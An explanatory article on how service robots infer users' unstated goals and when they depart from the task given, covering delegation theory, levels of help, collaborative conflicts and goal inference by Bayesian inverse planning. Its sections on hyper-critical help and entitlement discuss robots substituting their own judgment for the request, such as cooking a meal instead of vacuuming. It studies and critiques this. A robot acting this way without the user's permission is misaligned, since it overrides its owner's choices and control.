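# How robots infer a person's unstated goals, interests and wellbeing, and change the task they were given

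## What a request leaves unsaid

Service robots work for people outside factories, for example by cleaning floors or guiding museum visitors. People mostly direct them with short requests, which leave out most of what people want and some of what would be good for them. Researchers in human–robot interaction, artificial intelligence and moral philosophy study how a robot could infer what is missing, and when it should change its task as a result. In the late 1990s, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, of Italy's National Research Council in Rome, began one line of theory by analysing what happens when one agent delegates a task to another. Filippo Cantucci, also at the council, has since worked with Falcone to build that theory into robots.

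Cantucci, Falcone and Marini (2023), in *Redefining User Expectations*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary museum visitor who asks a robot to plan a visit to the room where a famous Picasso hangs. She wears sensors that collect physiological data linked to her emotional states. The room is crowded with a long wait, and her profile records a passion for the Italian Renaissance, so the robot might recommend Michelangelo's room instead. If her blood sugar drops, it might recommend a short stop at the museum bar. If her heart rate becomes abnormal, it might call a doctor or an ambulance. The paper also reports a museum experiment, in which the robot learned about visitors by asking them questions.

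### Request, goal, interest, wellbeing

In delegation theory, the *user* (the papers write "client") gives the robot a *task*, a pair τ = (α, p), where α is an action and p is the state of the world that the action should bring about. Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999) explains why the two belong together. Anyone who delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and anyone who asks for a result also asks for at least one action that produces it, even if they don't know which. In the Picasso request, α is planning the route and p is the visitor standing in front of the painting. A robot can keep p and change α, for example by taking a back staircase. It can also drop p, as it does when it proposes Michelangelo instead. The theory grades such changes by how much of the task remains.

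A *goal* is a state of affairs that the user has in mind and wants. The visitor's goal is to see the Picasso, and walking through the galleries is only her way of doing that.

An *active goal* is one that the visitor already has but did not mention in this request. The published scenario contains no clear case, so suppose that she also means to catch a train at five. Cantucci and Falcone, in *A Cognitive Approach to Model Intelligent Collaboration in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), use "active goals" a little loosely, both for states of affairs that the user has already planned to achieve and for those that she could be interested in achieving. It is clearer to keep the term for existing plans and count the rest as interests, because the robot can be right or wrong about a plan the visitor has made, and she can confirm it, whereas a plan she might reasonably have made is the robot's conjecture,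 which she may not have considered until the robot asks.

An *interest* is something that would serve the user's goals or be good for her, whether or not she knows about it or pursues it. The detour to Michelangelo and the stop at the bar both serve her interests, but in different senses of the word. The visitor *takes* an interest in Renaissance art, which is a fact about her tastes that she could report if asked. Eating something is *in* her interest, which is a claim about what is good for her and could be true even if she has no appetite. The robot needs a record of her preferences to support the Michelangelo suggestion and some knowledge of physiology to support the stop at the bar. If it stores both kinds of interest under one label, it will have trouble judging how confident to be in either.

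*Wellbeing* is how well the user's life goes for her, which can differ from what she asks for or prefers. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in, but the sensors in the museum example measure something narrower. The paper introduces their readings as signs of emotion, though both of its medical examples use them as signs of physical health. A reading such as low blood sugar is decent evidence that the visitor is faring badly at that moment, but she may not be enjoying herself just because her pulse is steady.

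In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel makes similar distinctions for AI systems in general, listing six things that a system could follow: the person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interest or wellbeing, and moral values. A robot that followed the visitor's instructions would take her to the queue. It would probably do the same if it followed her intentions, since she does intend to see the Picasso. If she has lingered in front of Renaissance pictures before, her past behaviour might favour the Michelangelo. Her informed preference is what she would choose if she knew how long the wait was. On the day her blood sugar falls, it is in her interest to go to the bar. A robot that followed moral values would also consider people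 she never mentioned, such as the other visitors in the queue.

Gabriel's list treats interest and wellbeing as one item, "what is best for me, objectively speaking", and does not list a person's existing plans separately. A robot that spends an afternoon with someone needs to consider those plans too, because much of the harm it can do by obeying is to the rest of the person's schedule. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which later took up the list, argues against relying on revealed preferences alone, because they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (scaled down to what people expect to get).

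To act on what a request leaves unsaid, the robot needs a *user model*, a stored set of beliefs about the user's goals, beliefs, preferences and interests. One entry is "loves the Italian Renaissance". In Cantucci, Falcone and Marini's design, the robot builds this model during a profiling phase, using what the person tells it and non-verbal cues. It then weighs the delegated task against the model and the circumstances, such as how full a room is.

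*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute mental states to another agent and to use them to decide what to do. If the robot records that the visitor does not know about the queue, but this has no effect on the route it plans, it lacks a theory of mind in this sense, because it does not use what it recorded about her beliefs.

The program is a *BDI agent*, designed around beliefs, desires and intentions. In the museum, a belief might be that the Picasso room is full, a desire that the visitor should have a good tour, and an intention the route the program has committed to. These terms come from human psychology, but Cantucci and Falcone defend them as a functional description, a way to explain what a system does and why in terms people can follow, whatever the underlying computation. Their argument doesn't depend on the robot feeling or wanting anything.

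### Two ways a request can mislead

A request can mislead a robot because it is one step toward a larger goal, and a robot that doesn't know the goal may complete the step perfectly without advancing the goal. Suppose the visitor wants to see the Picasso because she teaches a class on Cubism next week. A robot that knows this can add the Braque in the next room, or offer another Cubist picture if the Picasso is away on loan. If she has instead promised her daughter a photograph of that particular painting, neither the Braque nor another Picasso will do. She makes the same request in both cases, so the robot needs to know her larger goal to tell which substitutes she would accept.

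The request can also conflict with the same person's other goals. A robot that does exactly what the visitor asked may keep her in the queue for an hour, making her miss her train or stand when she ought to be eating. Cantucci and Falcone describe these as goals or interests that the person "has not consciously evaluated", but the robot cannot tell from the request whether that is true. The visitor's silence about the train has at least three possible explanations. She may have forgotten it, already allowed for it, or decided that the Picasso is worth missing it for. She needs the robot to intervene only if she has forgotten. If she has chosen the Picasso over the train, a robot that steers her towards the station overrules her choice.

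A robot can sometimes tell an oversight from a decision by considering what the visitor could have known. If the conflict depends on a fact she had no way of knowing, an oversight is likely. She has not seen the Picasso room, so she probably did not take the wait into account. But she knows her own tastes better than the robot does, and presumably knew that she loved the Renaissance when she asked for the Picasso. This weakens the case for suggesting the Michelangelo. The robot can use her profile to choose which alternative to offer, but the queue is almost the only reason to offer one.

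### Why better instructions would not solve it

Falcone and Castelfranchi's account of delegation gives a reason to doubt that people could solve this problem by learning to give fuller instructions. Under what they call weak dependence, people delegate what they could do themselves, to save time or effort. Under strong dependence, the user cannot do the job alone, and this is where they expect autonomous agents to be mainly useful. The user may lack expertise, a physical skill or the ability to react in time, or may lack "local, decentralised and updated knowledge" of the situation. A user who needs help because she lacks that knowledge also lacks it when she phrases the request, which makes her instructions unreliable.

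Falcone and Castelfranchi add that the user's knowledge of both the world and the helper may be wrong as well as incomplete. They then list the problems a delegated task can have. It may be useful but impossible to carry out, as when the Picasso room has closed for the day. It may be useless, defeat its own purpose, or endanger the user's other goals. It may also be sound, but with a better way of meeting the user's needs available.

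A second museum example from Cantucci and Falcone shows several of these faults in one request. A visitor asks for a tour that includes a newly decorated stone room, and a literal plan puts that room last. The robot uses data on how full the rooms are to predict that there will be a long queue when the visitor arrives, and that the museum might close before they get in. The visitor may well miss the room under this plan. If the visitor uses a wheelchair, the robot can issue a priority pass, or it can reorder the rooms so that nobody else in the queue loses a place. The visitor could hardly have asked for the new order without the occupancy data, or for the pass without knowing the robot could issue one.

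People also leave requests open on purpose. Falcone and Castelfranchi call it "open delegation" when the user specifies a result and leaves the means to the helper. They argue that handing an action to any autonomous agent involves some openness, since the agent must at least monitor and adapt what it does. Gabriel cites a related point from the philosopher Michael Bratman, that intentions are parts of larger plans, which are typically partial and filled in as details come up. On this account, the visitor's wishes may themselves be incomplete. She may not have decided what to do about a long queue because no queue had come up.

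This argument shows that a robot which treats every request as complete and correct will often serve people badly, but not that the robot should act on its own conclusion. If the visitor's only handicap is that she does not know about the queue, the robot can tell her and let her choose. Falcone and Castelfranchi allow for this, since on their account the helper may either propose a different action or carry it out directly. Carrying it out without asking needs a further reason, such as an emergency, a user who cannot take in the information, or a decision so small that she would rather not hear about it. Of the three departures in the Picasso scenario, only the call to the doctor goes ahead without her agreement, and an emergency might justify it.

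The same paper also acknowledges that a more intelligent and autonomous helper obeys less promptly and is more likely to give the user something she didn't expect. Even a correct inference can surprise someone who only wanted to see a painting.

### Home and care robots in late 2026

Most robots in people's homes are much simpler than the museum guide. Robot vacuum cleaners sell in large numbers. The Chinese maker Dreame shipped 1.5 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix’*. General-purpose robots have also begun to reach buyers. Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reported that the manufacturer PrimeBOT started delivering personal robots in seven Chinese cities on October 1 and announced its 10,000th unit in November. That figure is for robots built, so it doesn't show how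 many do chores in people's homes.

In care, the closest example to the scenario is a pilot project. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a wheeled robot, a Stretch 4, that a University of New Hampshire laboratory has placed with Brenda and Brian Marquis. Brian has dementia and a brain injury. Several times a day, the robot rolls into the living room and prompts him to eat lunch, drink water or exercise. These prompts serve interests he may not have in mind at the time. Before starting the exercise video, the robot asks him to answer yes or no to whether he wants to exercise now.

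Heavier physical care is still at the prototype stage. AIREC, a humanoid from Waseda University and its partners, has moved a patient-sized mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair in the laboratory without human help. The mannequin weighed 15 kilograms, and the robot's shoulders are too weak to lift people over about 50 kilograms, according to *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Housework is further along but unreliable. In trials that the American company Figure published in September, its humanoids completed 56% of attempts at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes new to them, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

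The robotics company 1X is taking pre-orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot, with American deliveries due to start in 2026. It plans to have remote staff supervise the harder jobs. Dreame intends to unveil a two-armed household robot in the new year but has not given a price or launch date. Jianghao Huo, the head of its home-robot strategy, told The Business Times that large-scale use of humanoids in homes is more than two to three years away, partly because they cost too much.

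## How far a robot can depart from the task it was given

Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory of delegation distinguishes the ways a helper can do less than the user asked, more than that, or something different. For example, someone expecting guests at six might tell her robot to vacuum the living-room carpet. The task is τ = (α, p), where the action α is vacuuming and the result p is a clean carpet by six.

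### Delegating and adopting a task

A person *delegates* when she needs or likes another agent's action and includes it in her own plan. The helper *adopts* the task when it takes on her goal because it is hers, and keeps that goal only as long as she does. If the guests cancel and she stops caring about the carpet, a robot that had adopted her goal would drop the goal too. Falcone and Castelfranchi write the two relations as Delegates(A, B, τ) and Adopts(B, A, τ), where A is the user, B is the helper and τ is the task.

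Cantucci and Falcone's *Collaborative Autonomy* (2022) adds two arguments to the delegation and adoption operators, the context C and the user's goal g, giving Delegates(A, B, C, τ, g) and Adopts(B, A, C, τ, g). The goal is a separate argument because the task's result p "includes or corresponds to" it, so the two can differ. For example, an owner who asks for a clean carpet may only want a room fit for visitors.

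Each relation consists of mental states, so one can exist without the other. In *weak delegation*, the user simply counts on something that the helper will do anyway. Suppose the robot vacuums every day at four, and its owner leaves the carpet to it without a word. On Falcone and Castelfranchi's definition, she has delegated the job if:

1. she wants the carpet clean;
2. she believes that the robot is able to clean it;
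3. she believes that it will do so in time and, if it is the kind of agent that has intentions, that it intends to;
4. she prefers to get the job done through the robot;
5. she has the goal of getting it done that way;
6. she therefore means not to do it herself.

The first four make up her trust in the robot, and the last two make up her decision to rely on it. None of this requires the robot to have mental states, so it would also apply to a vacuum cleaner on a timer.

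If she tells the robot to do the job and it accepts, she is using *strict delegation*, which rests on an agreement and always comes paired with strict adoption. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the pair a contract. The robot now believes that it can clean the carpet and that she wants this done, intends to do it for her, and is socially committed to her to do it. All of this, along with her own beliefs and goals about the job, must be mutual belief between them, which roughly means that each believes it and believes that the other does too. These beliefs, goals and commitments all concern τ, so the contract alone doesn't permit the robot to tidy the hall.

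### Closed and open delegation

In *closed delegation*, the user specifies the task completely and expects the helper only to carry it out. The owner would come close to this if she told the robot which machine to use, where to start and how many passes to make. In *open delegation*, she might say only "get the carpet clean by six" and also leave the robot what Falcone and Castelfranchi call meta-actions, such as searching for a plan and choosing between alternatives. The decisions she leaves to the robot make up its *discretion*.

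A request can also leave open whether to act at all. If a user says "vacuum if there are crumbs", she has set the condition and the robot only has to check it. If she says "vacuum if it needs it", the robot also has to decide what counts as needing it. Separately, she might give up control, which here means the task of checking that the job has succeeded. She can inspect the carpet herself, leave that to the robot, ask someone else to do it, or skip the check. On Falcone and Castelfranchi's account, the robot's autonomy grows as she specifies less, checks less and leaves it more decisions.

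What counts as a departure from a request depends on how open the request was. Suppose a robot cleans its owner's carpet with a manual sweeper. If she told it to vacuum, it has changed the action. If she told it only to get the carpet clean, it has done what she delegated, because she left the choice of means to it. Her wording may not settle the matter, since many people say "vacuum" when they just mean "clean". Falcone and Castelfranchi define closed and open delegation separately from each party's point of view, and they point out that different readings of one specification can lead to conflict. For example, an owner who thinks she gave a closed order may think the robot overstepped by using the sweeper, while the robot treats it as following her request.

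### Seven levels of help

The list of levels has changed. In 1999, Falcone and Castelfranchi defined five: literal help, over-help, critical help, critical over-help and hyper-critical help. They mentioned sub help only in passing. *Collaborative Autonomy* adds sub help and critical sub help but drops hyper-critical help, which makes six. *Redefining User Expectations* restores hyper-critical help, which makes seven. The table applies all seven to the carpet example. Where the robot changes the method, it does so because a baby is asleep next door.

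| Level | What the robot does with the task | The carpet request |
|---|---|---|
| Sub help | Achieves only part of the result | Vacuums half the carpet before its battery runs out |
| Literal help | Does exactly what the user delegated | Vacuums the whole carpet by six |
| Over-help | Does more, leaving the user's plan intact | Vacuums the carpet, then the hall where the guests will come in |
| Critical help | Achieves the relevant results by a different action or plan | Cleans the whole carpet with a manual sweeper |
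| Critical sub help | Achieves part of the result by a different action or plan | Uses the sweeper but finishes only half the carpet |
| Critical over-help | Does more and also changes the action or plan | Uses the sweeper on the carpet, then on the hall |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves a goal or interest the user did not take into account, and does not deliver all she delegated | Leaves the carpet and cooks her a meal, because she has eaten nothing all day |

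Six of these levels form a grid. The robot delivers part of the result, all of it or more, and either keeps the user's method or changes it. Hyper-critical help lies outside the grid because the robot is working towards a different result.

To provide over-help, the robot needs to know why the person wants the task done, even though over-help looks like the safest way to do more. *Collaborative Autonomy* describes the delegated task as part of a "hierarchically superior plan", which here is getting the house ready for guests. Vacuuming the hall helps with that plan, but it would do nothing for the owner if she wanted the carpet clean only so that she could photograph it for an online sale.

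Sub help is usually a failure. In *Redefining User Expectations*, it occurs whenever the robot attempts literal help and can't complete the task, but still achieves a sub-goal. The table's example of a half-clean carpet fits, since the robot did not choose to stop halfway.

The definition of hyper-critical help has also changed slightly. In the 1999 version, the helper does not perform the delegated action and does not "totally" achieve the delegated result, so it may achieve part of it. In the newer version, the helper does not satisfy the result. The newer version also adds that the goal need only be one the user did not consider in that particular interaction. It can therefore be an active goal, meaning a plan she already has but did not mention. If she arranged last week to collect a coat from the cleaner's before it closes, a robot that leaves the carpet to fetch the coat gives hyper-critical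 help, as it does when it cooks her a meal.

### The same act can be critical or hyper-critical

The same substitution can count as critical or hyper-critical help, depending on which goal the robot attributes to the user. In the museum example, the visitor asks to see a Picasso and the robot takes her to the Michelangelo. If her goal is to enjoy some art, the robot has met that goal with a different work, which is critical help. If her goal is to see that particular Picasso, the robot has failed to meet it and has acted on a taste she didn't mention, which is hyper-critical help.

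The same thing can happen at home. Suppose the robot is running late, so it shuts the living-room door and sets the kitchen table for the guests. This is critical help if the owner just wants somewhere presentable to sit. But if one of the guests is her landlord, coming to inspect the living-room carpet, the robot has failed her.

The difficulty comes from the word "relevant" in Falcone and Castelfranchi's 1999 definition of critical help. They require the helper to achieve the relevant results of the request, but they give no test of relevance. The robot has to decide what the user wanted, and if it describes her goal vaguely enough, almost any substitution will qualify. If it decides that she wants a pleasant evening, it could put on a film and leave the carpet as it is. Whether its action counts as critical help therefore depends on its guess about the user as well as on what it did. A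 designer can reduce this problem by having the robot settle on a goal before it looks for alternatives, and by making that goal specific enough for the user to recognise as hers.

Published work on museum robots does not clearly separate critical help from hyper-critical help. In *Autonomous Critical Help by a Robotic Assistant*, Cantucci and Falcone (2022) describe critical help as a substantial change to the request, made to serve needs that the user "cannot or has not been able to assess". This is close to the 1999 definition of hyper-critical help, a level missing from their list. *Redefining User Expectations* reports a museum experiment in which visitors chose an artistic period, and a robot giving "critical help" could include well-known works from other periods. The label fits if a visitor mainly wanted a good tour. If the period was essential to the request, the robot did not deliver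 all of the result, and its help was critical sub help or hyper-critical help.

### Collaborative conflicts

Whenever the robot changes the task for the user's sake, there is at least an apparent conflict, because she wants it to do one thing and it is doing another. Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* (2000) calls this a *collaborative conflict*. The paper excludes conflicts over who monitors the task, and those in which the helper misunderstands the request, misreads the user's plan or has interests of its own. It therefore assumes that the helper has read the user correctly and only wants to help her, which is a lot to assume of a robot that has to guess her goals. Even with such a helper, the paper finds three reasons why she might object.

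One risk is that the robot's change won't fit the rest of its owner's plan. A plan often assigns different actions to different agents, and a helper that changes its own part may interfere with the others or duplicate their work. If the owner's husband is cooking in the kitchen, the robot gets in his way by seating the guests there. If he has already made her something to eat, the robot's meal goes to waste. Open delegation makes such mistakes likely, because the robot may know only its own part of the plan and the owner may not know how the robot means to carry out that part.

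The user may also disagree with the robot about what its action will achieve. The owner might know from experience that the manual sweeper leaves cat hair in the carpet. Because this disagreement is about a fact, they can often settle it by looking at the carpet, though perhaps not before the guests arrive.

The remaining cause is lack of *entitlement* to take the initiative. Even if the robot's plan works and fits with everyone else's, the owner may object that it was not the robot's place to decide whether she had eaten. Falcone and Castelfranchi connect such objections with power, jobs, subordination and roles, and say that the subject goes beyond their analysis of plans. In *Conflicts within and for Collaboration*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2002) treat a role as a class of delegated tasks. They argue that workers who systematically break rules in order to collaborate can be useful to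 an organisation and affect how it evolves. Someone who oversteps a role is therefore not always a bad helper.

Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, argue that a helper decides to adjust its own autonomy because it has more or less confidence in itself, or in the circumstances, than the user showed when she delegated the task. A robot that replaces the vacuum with the sweeper has more confidence in its own judgement than she showed. A robot can also reduce its autonomy, for example by asking her to move a heavy sofa that she had assumed it could manage.

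### A user who never agreed to the initiative

Falcone and Castelfranchi expect users and helpers to settle most of these conflicts quickly because the helper means well and the user expects some initiative, having normally entitled it, "either explicitly or implicitly", to give deeper help. In a footnote, they define a helper as entitled to pursue a task through the delegation when it is common knowledge between helper and user that the user is committed not to oppose the helper or be astonished if it pursues that task.

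Suppose an owner bought her robot last week and has so far only given it orders. She has made no commitment about meals, and even if she would secretly be glad of a cooked meal, this isn't common knowledge between her and the robot. The definition also ties entitlement to the task she delegated, so by asking the robot to vacuum, she entitled it to vacuum. The robot needs a further grant from her to give deeper help, and the second reason for optimism assumes that she has made one. If she is astonished to find that the robot cooked dinner and left the carpet dirty, that is fairly good evidence that she hasn't.

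A person's role often lets them depart from a task without explicit permission. Castelfranchi's *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents* describes an institutional form of delegation in which one party also empowers the other and passes on some responsibility or duty. A professional carer who skips the vacuuming to feed a client who has not eaten is probably acting within such a role, and the client knows roughly what the role includes. Home robots have no comparable role yet. Some owners will treat them as assistants and others as appliances, so a robot can't assume that its owner has implicitly agreed to much.

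The other reason, the helper's good intention, can calm the owner only if she believes in it. Cantucci and Falcone, in their 2023 paper, list four kinds of conflict that deeper help can cause:

- *misunderstandings*, in which the person doesn't see why the robot acted as it did;
- *doubts*, in which she suspects it of serving its own goals or someone else's;
- *susceptibility*, in which she finds its behaviour unacceptable;
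- *refusals*, in which she does not consider it entitled to make such a proposal at all.

They want the robot to explain itself, to address at least the doubts and misunderstandings. Explanation does less to address the other two. The owner can understand why the robot cooked, believe that it meant well, and still think that making dinner was not its place. *Redefining User Expectations* also acknowledges that users may be reluctant to accept the robot as a tutor when they did not ask for one.

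*Collaborative Autonomy* says, oddly, that deeper help need not require "a discussion or an agreement". This makes sense if the user has already authorised the robot to act, but the paper seems to rely more on her verdict afterwards, since the museum visitor says at the end whether the tour was satisfactory. Later approval can show that the robot guessed well, but it can't replace permission, because an owner whose landlord has just left without seeing a clean carpet can only complain.

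One could reply that the robot was still helping her, whether or not she agreed, but philosophers disagree about whether help has to be accepted. Bottazzi and Troquard, in *On Help and Interpersonal Control*, cite Raimo Tuomela's view that someone helps another person only if they contribute to that person's goal and the person accepts the contribution. Bottazzi and Troquard reject the second condition and hold that people can help someone who is unaware of it or unwilling. In their archetypal case, helper a makes sure that if b is trying to achieve φ, then φ comes about. In their notation, this can be written as E_a(A_b φ → φ), where E means "brings about" and A means "tries to bring about". They borrow the example of a father who watches his one-year-old learning to use a spoon and puts the food in the child's mouth only if the child misses.

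On this view, the robot helps the owner by using the sweeper, even if she never accepted the change, because she is trying to get the carpet clean. Cooking dinner is harder to count as help, since she was not trying to eat. Bottazzi and Troquard also classify help as a weak form of control over another person's agency. Such control can also be hostile, as when a driver speeds up whenever a neighbour tries to change lanes. So even if the robot helped her, it may not have had permission.

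Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) draw on Castelfranchi and Falcone's work in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal for AI agents that treats the transfer of authority as part of delegation, along with clear roles and boundaries. They warn against a wide "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that an agent carries out without thinking critically about them. When a request seems safe but is ambiguous in context, they want the agent to challenge the person who made it or ask a human to verify it. This differs from deeper help because an agent that objects has not yet replaced the task. They have not tested the framework on home robots, but an owner could apply the same idea when she sets hers up. She might let the robot change its methods freely but forbid it to abandon a task without asking. It could then use the sweeper but not cook dinner instead. The kitchen table would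 still be a problem, because the robot wouldn't know from this rule whether she wanted a clean carpet or just somewhere to seat her guests.

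## Working out the goals and beliefs behind a request

A robot can work out the goal behind a request by collecting evidence about the user, storing it in its user model, and inferring the goal that best explains what the user said and did. Suppose a woman asks her robot for coffee at nine in the evening. She may want to stay awake and work, or she may just like a warm drink at that hour. If she wants to work, the robot should brew the coffee strong and might bring it to her desk. If she drinks it out of habit, decaffeinated coffee might suit her just as well and let her sleep.

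### Where the evidence comes from

A robot can ask a person what she wants, and for some details it has to. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate a person's phone, separates missing details that the agent can recover from the user's history, such as a steady habit, from those that only the user can supply, such as what is different about today. A robot might learn from a month of observation that she takes milk, but not that she heard about a deadline this afternoon.

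Past requests can help a robot interpret an incomplete one. In an example from *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (2026), a user asks an agent to put a book on the table, then calls to it from across the room. The agent hears only "Could you switch on", and the room contains a lamp, a television and a microwave. It chooses the lamp because it associates books with reading and reading with lamps, and because this user has followed requests about books with requests about lamps before.

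What people do while they speak is also evidence of what they want. In *OmniSmartHome*, Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) built a set of smart-home requests that make sense only with a picture and a sound recording of the room. The agent has to see where the speaker is pointing to obey "turn that off", and has to know who is talking to switch off the air conditioner in "my room".

A robot can learn what people want from a room even when nobody is in it, because the people who live there have already arranged it to suit themselves. Rohin Shah and colleagues developed this idea in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). If a fragile vase stands unbroken on a route that people use every day, they have presumably been walking around it, so a robot can infer that they want it to stay intact.

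Each of these cues can mean different things for different people. An open laptop at nine in the evening suggests work for one person and a film for another. The robot in *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) therefore builds up a memory over days of how its user usually acts and what help they have had, and uses it to interpret each cue.

### What the robot stores

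Some robots, like the museum robot, fill their user model by asking questions, but a household robot can also learn by watching. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) describes GAP, a program that does this. A language model reads each day's log of the objects people moved and keeps a list of the user's goals, such as making a cereal breakfast. For each goal, GAP stores a graph of the moves that usually make it up, with counts of how often one move follows another and at what point each happens. It gives recent days more weight because habits change.

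The log also includes the robot's own actions, some of which are mistakes. In a simulation, Patel and Chernova deleted the actions that the user had rejected, so that the robot wouldn't learn from them. As a result, the share of the user's actions that the robot made unnecessary fell by 14.3 percentage points. They suspect that the remaining data no longer resembled the household where the robot had to work, because some of its actions there go wrong.

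A robot also needs to record what it saw separately from what it inferred. If it saw only an open laptop but records "worked late", it will later treat its own guess as a fact about the person's habits and be slightly more confident the next time it makes the same guess.

### Writing the inference as rules

A programmer can write rules by hand for inferring a person's goal from evidence. For example, if the user asks for coffee after eight and her laptop is open, a rule might add the belief that she intends to work. In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, this new belief can activate a desire to keep her supplied with coffee, and the agent then commits to a plan such as brewing a full pot.

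Pineda, Hernández and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative and Conceptual Inference in Service Robots*, give their robot Golem-III a knowledge base that includes people's preferences and obligations. In their example, a supermarket customer asks a robot for a beer. The knowledge base includes a rule that only people over eighteen may have alcohol, so the robot asks the customer's age. It then goes to the drinks shelf and finds no Heineken. It diagnoses what went wrong (someone has put the beer on the food shelf), decides what to do (tell the manager and still deliver the beer), and makes a plan. When the beer is not on the food shelf either, the robot repeats these steps, concludes that the shop has run out, and offers the customer a Malz.

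Anyone who disagrees with a decision like this can find the rule behind it and change it, which is an advantage in a home. But somebody has to foresee the cases. The coffee rule misfires whenever she is watching a film on the laptop, until a programmer adds an exception. Pineda and colleagues use a *non-monotonic* knowledge base, which lets the robot withdraw a conclusion when a new fact undermines it. This works well for exceptions that are already in the knowledge base. A plain rule also doesn't indicate how sure the robot should be, because it fires in the same way whether the laptop is nearly conclusive evidence of work or only a weak hint.

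### Inverse planning

When people plan, they start from a goal and pick actions that serve it. In *inverse planning*, a robot observes a person's actions and infers which goal would have made them sensible. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed the idea in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009) as an account of how people understand one another.

The robot needs a *prior*, which is how probable each goal is before it looks at the evidence, and a *likelihood*, which is how probable the evidence would be if the user had that goal. Bayes' rule combines them into a *posterior*, the probability of the goal given the evidence:

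P(g | e) = P(e | g) × P(g) / Σ P(e | g′) × P(g′)

Here g is a goal, e is the evidence, and the sum runs over every goal g′ on the robot's list.

Suppose that when a woman asks her robot for coffee at nine in the evening, she wants to stay awake and work 30% of the time, and wants a warm drink from habit the other 70%. Tonight her laptop is open. She has it open on 80% of the evenings when she works and on 20% of the others. Multiplying the probability of each motive by the probability of an open laptop given that motive gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for work and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for habit, so the posterior probability of work is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. Seeing the laptop roughly doubles the probability that she is working, but there is still more than a one-in-three chance that she isn't. What the robot should do depends on how bad each mistake would be for her.

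The laptop has this effect because she is four times as likely to have it open when she works as on a free evening. If she also left it open on 60% of her free evenings, the posterior would be 0.24/0.66, or about 0.36, and the robot would have learned little. The robot also needs to avoid counting one clue twice. If she always switches on the desk lamp when she opens the laptop, seeing the lamp lit as well adds no further evidence that she is working.

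The 0.8 and 0.2 come from counting past evenings. A robot that has not watched her for long can calculate likelihoods instead, by assuming that she acts roughly rationally. The usual formula for *noisy-rational* choice is:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β × Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′, g))

Q(s, a, g) measures how good action a is in situation s for someone with goal g. The robot gets it from a planner, which works out how well she could do after taking that action. The sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her. β sets how reliably she picks the best action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost never makes a mistake.

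Suppose she can sit at her desk or on the sofa while the coffee brews. If she wants to work, the desk is worth 2 and the sofa 0. If she doesn't, the desk is worth 0 and the sofa 1. With β = 1, she would pick the sofa with probability 0.12 if she were going to work and 0.73 if she weren't. So if she sits on the sofa, the probability of work drops from 0.63 to about 0.22. With β = 3, it drops below 0.005, and the robot is almost certain that she has finished for the day because she sat down for a minute. The inference therefore depends heavily on β. No single value captures the systematic ways in which people are irrational, and these cause more trouble when a robot tries to infer what would be good for someone.

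Patel and Chernova find three weaknesses in robots that infer goals like this and then plan towards them. The robots usually need a complete list of possible goals, with past actions labelled by goal. They help only with what the person is doing now, and only once the evidence points clearly to one goal, which may be too late to be useful. They also tend to ignore people's habits. A robot that uses the same prior for everybody can't predict that a particular person will want coffee at eight in the morning.

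The coffee calculation avoids the last of these because its prior comes from the woman's own evenings, but it is still open to the first. If the coffee is for her brother, who has just arrived, a robot that considers only work and habit as goals can't discover this. It will keep dividing all the probability between those two, and may become very confident in one of them.

GAP deals with part of this problem by allowing for actions it can't explain. It keeps many competing guesses, called particles, about which goals the user is pursuing. Each time she moves an object, GAP works out how well each guess explains the move as the next step of a goal already begun, the start of a new one, or an unclear action, which has a fixed probability of 0.001. It then gives more weight to the guesses that explain the move well and less to the others. If she puts back something the robot moved, the guesses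 in which the robot's move counted as progress lose weight. The household helper in *MindZero* (2026) also revises its guess as it watches someone act, and plans its help around the remaining uncertainty.

### Asking a language model for candidates

A language model, or a vision-language model that also takes images, can suggest goals that nobody listed in advance. If a person asks for coffee when there is a second cup on the table and an unfamiliar coat in the hall, the model might well suggest that the coffee is for a guest.

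*TaskGround* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that would be hard to write rules for. A grandmother tells her robot that the storm is getting worse, rain is coming into the office and her grandson is about to call. She asks it to get her cup and the small table ready in there, but does not mention that both are dirty or ask it to shut the window. The program has a language model pick out the objects that matter, then list, in order, the conditions that should hold at the end: window closed, table clean, cup clean, cup on table. A fixed set of household rules adds steps the model may have left out, such as closing a dishwasher before starting it. The program then chooses its actions.

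This method doesn't weigh possible goals reliably. A language model will give a goal a score of 0.63 if a programmer asks it to, but goals with that score won't necessarily turn out to be right 63% of the time. Its suggestions also start from what people in general want. One remedy is to use the language model to suggest goals and Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each one is. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did something close to this in their 2024 work on cooperative language-guided inverse planning. Their assistant considers what the person might be planning, uses a language model to estimate how likely she would be to phrase her instruction that way under each plan, and combines those estimates with the evidence of her actions.

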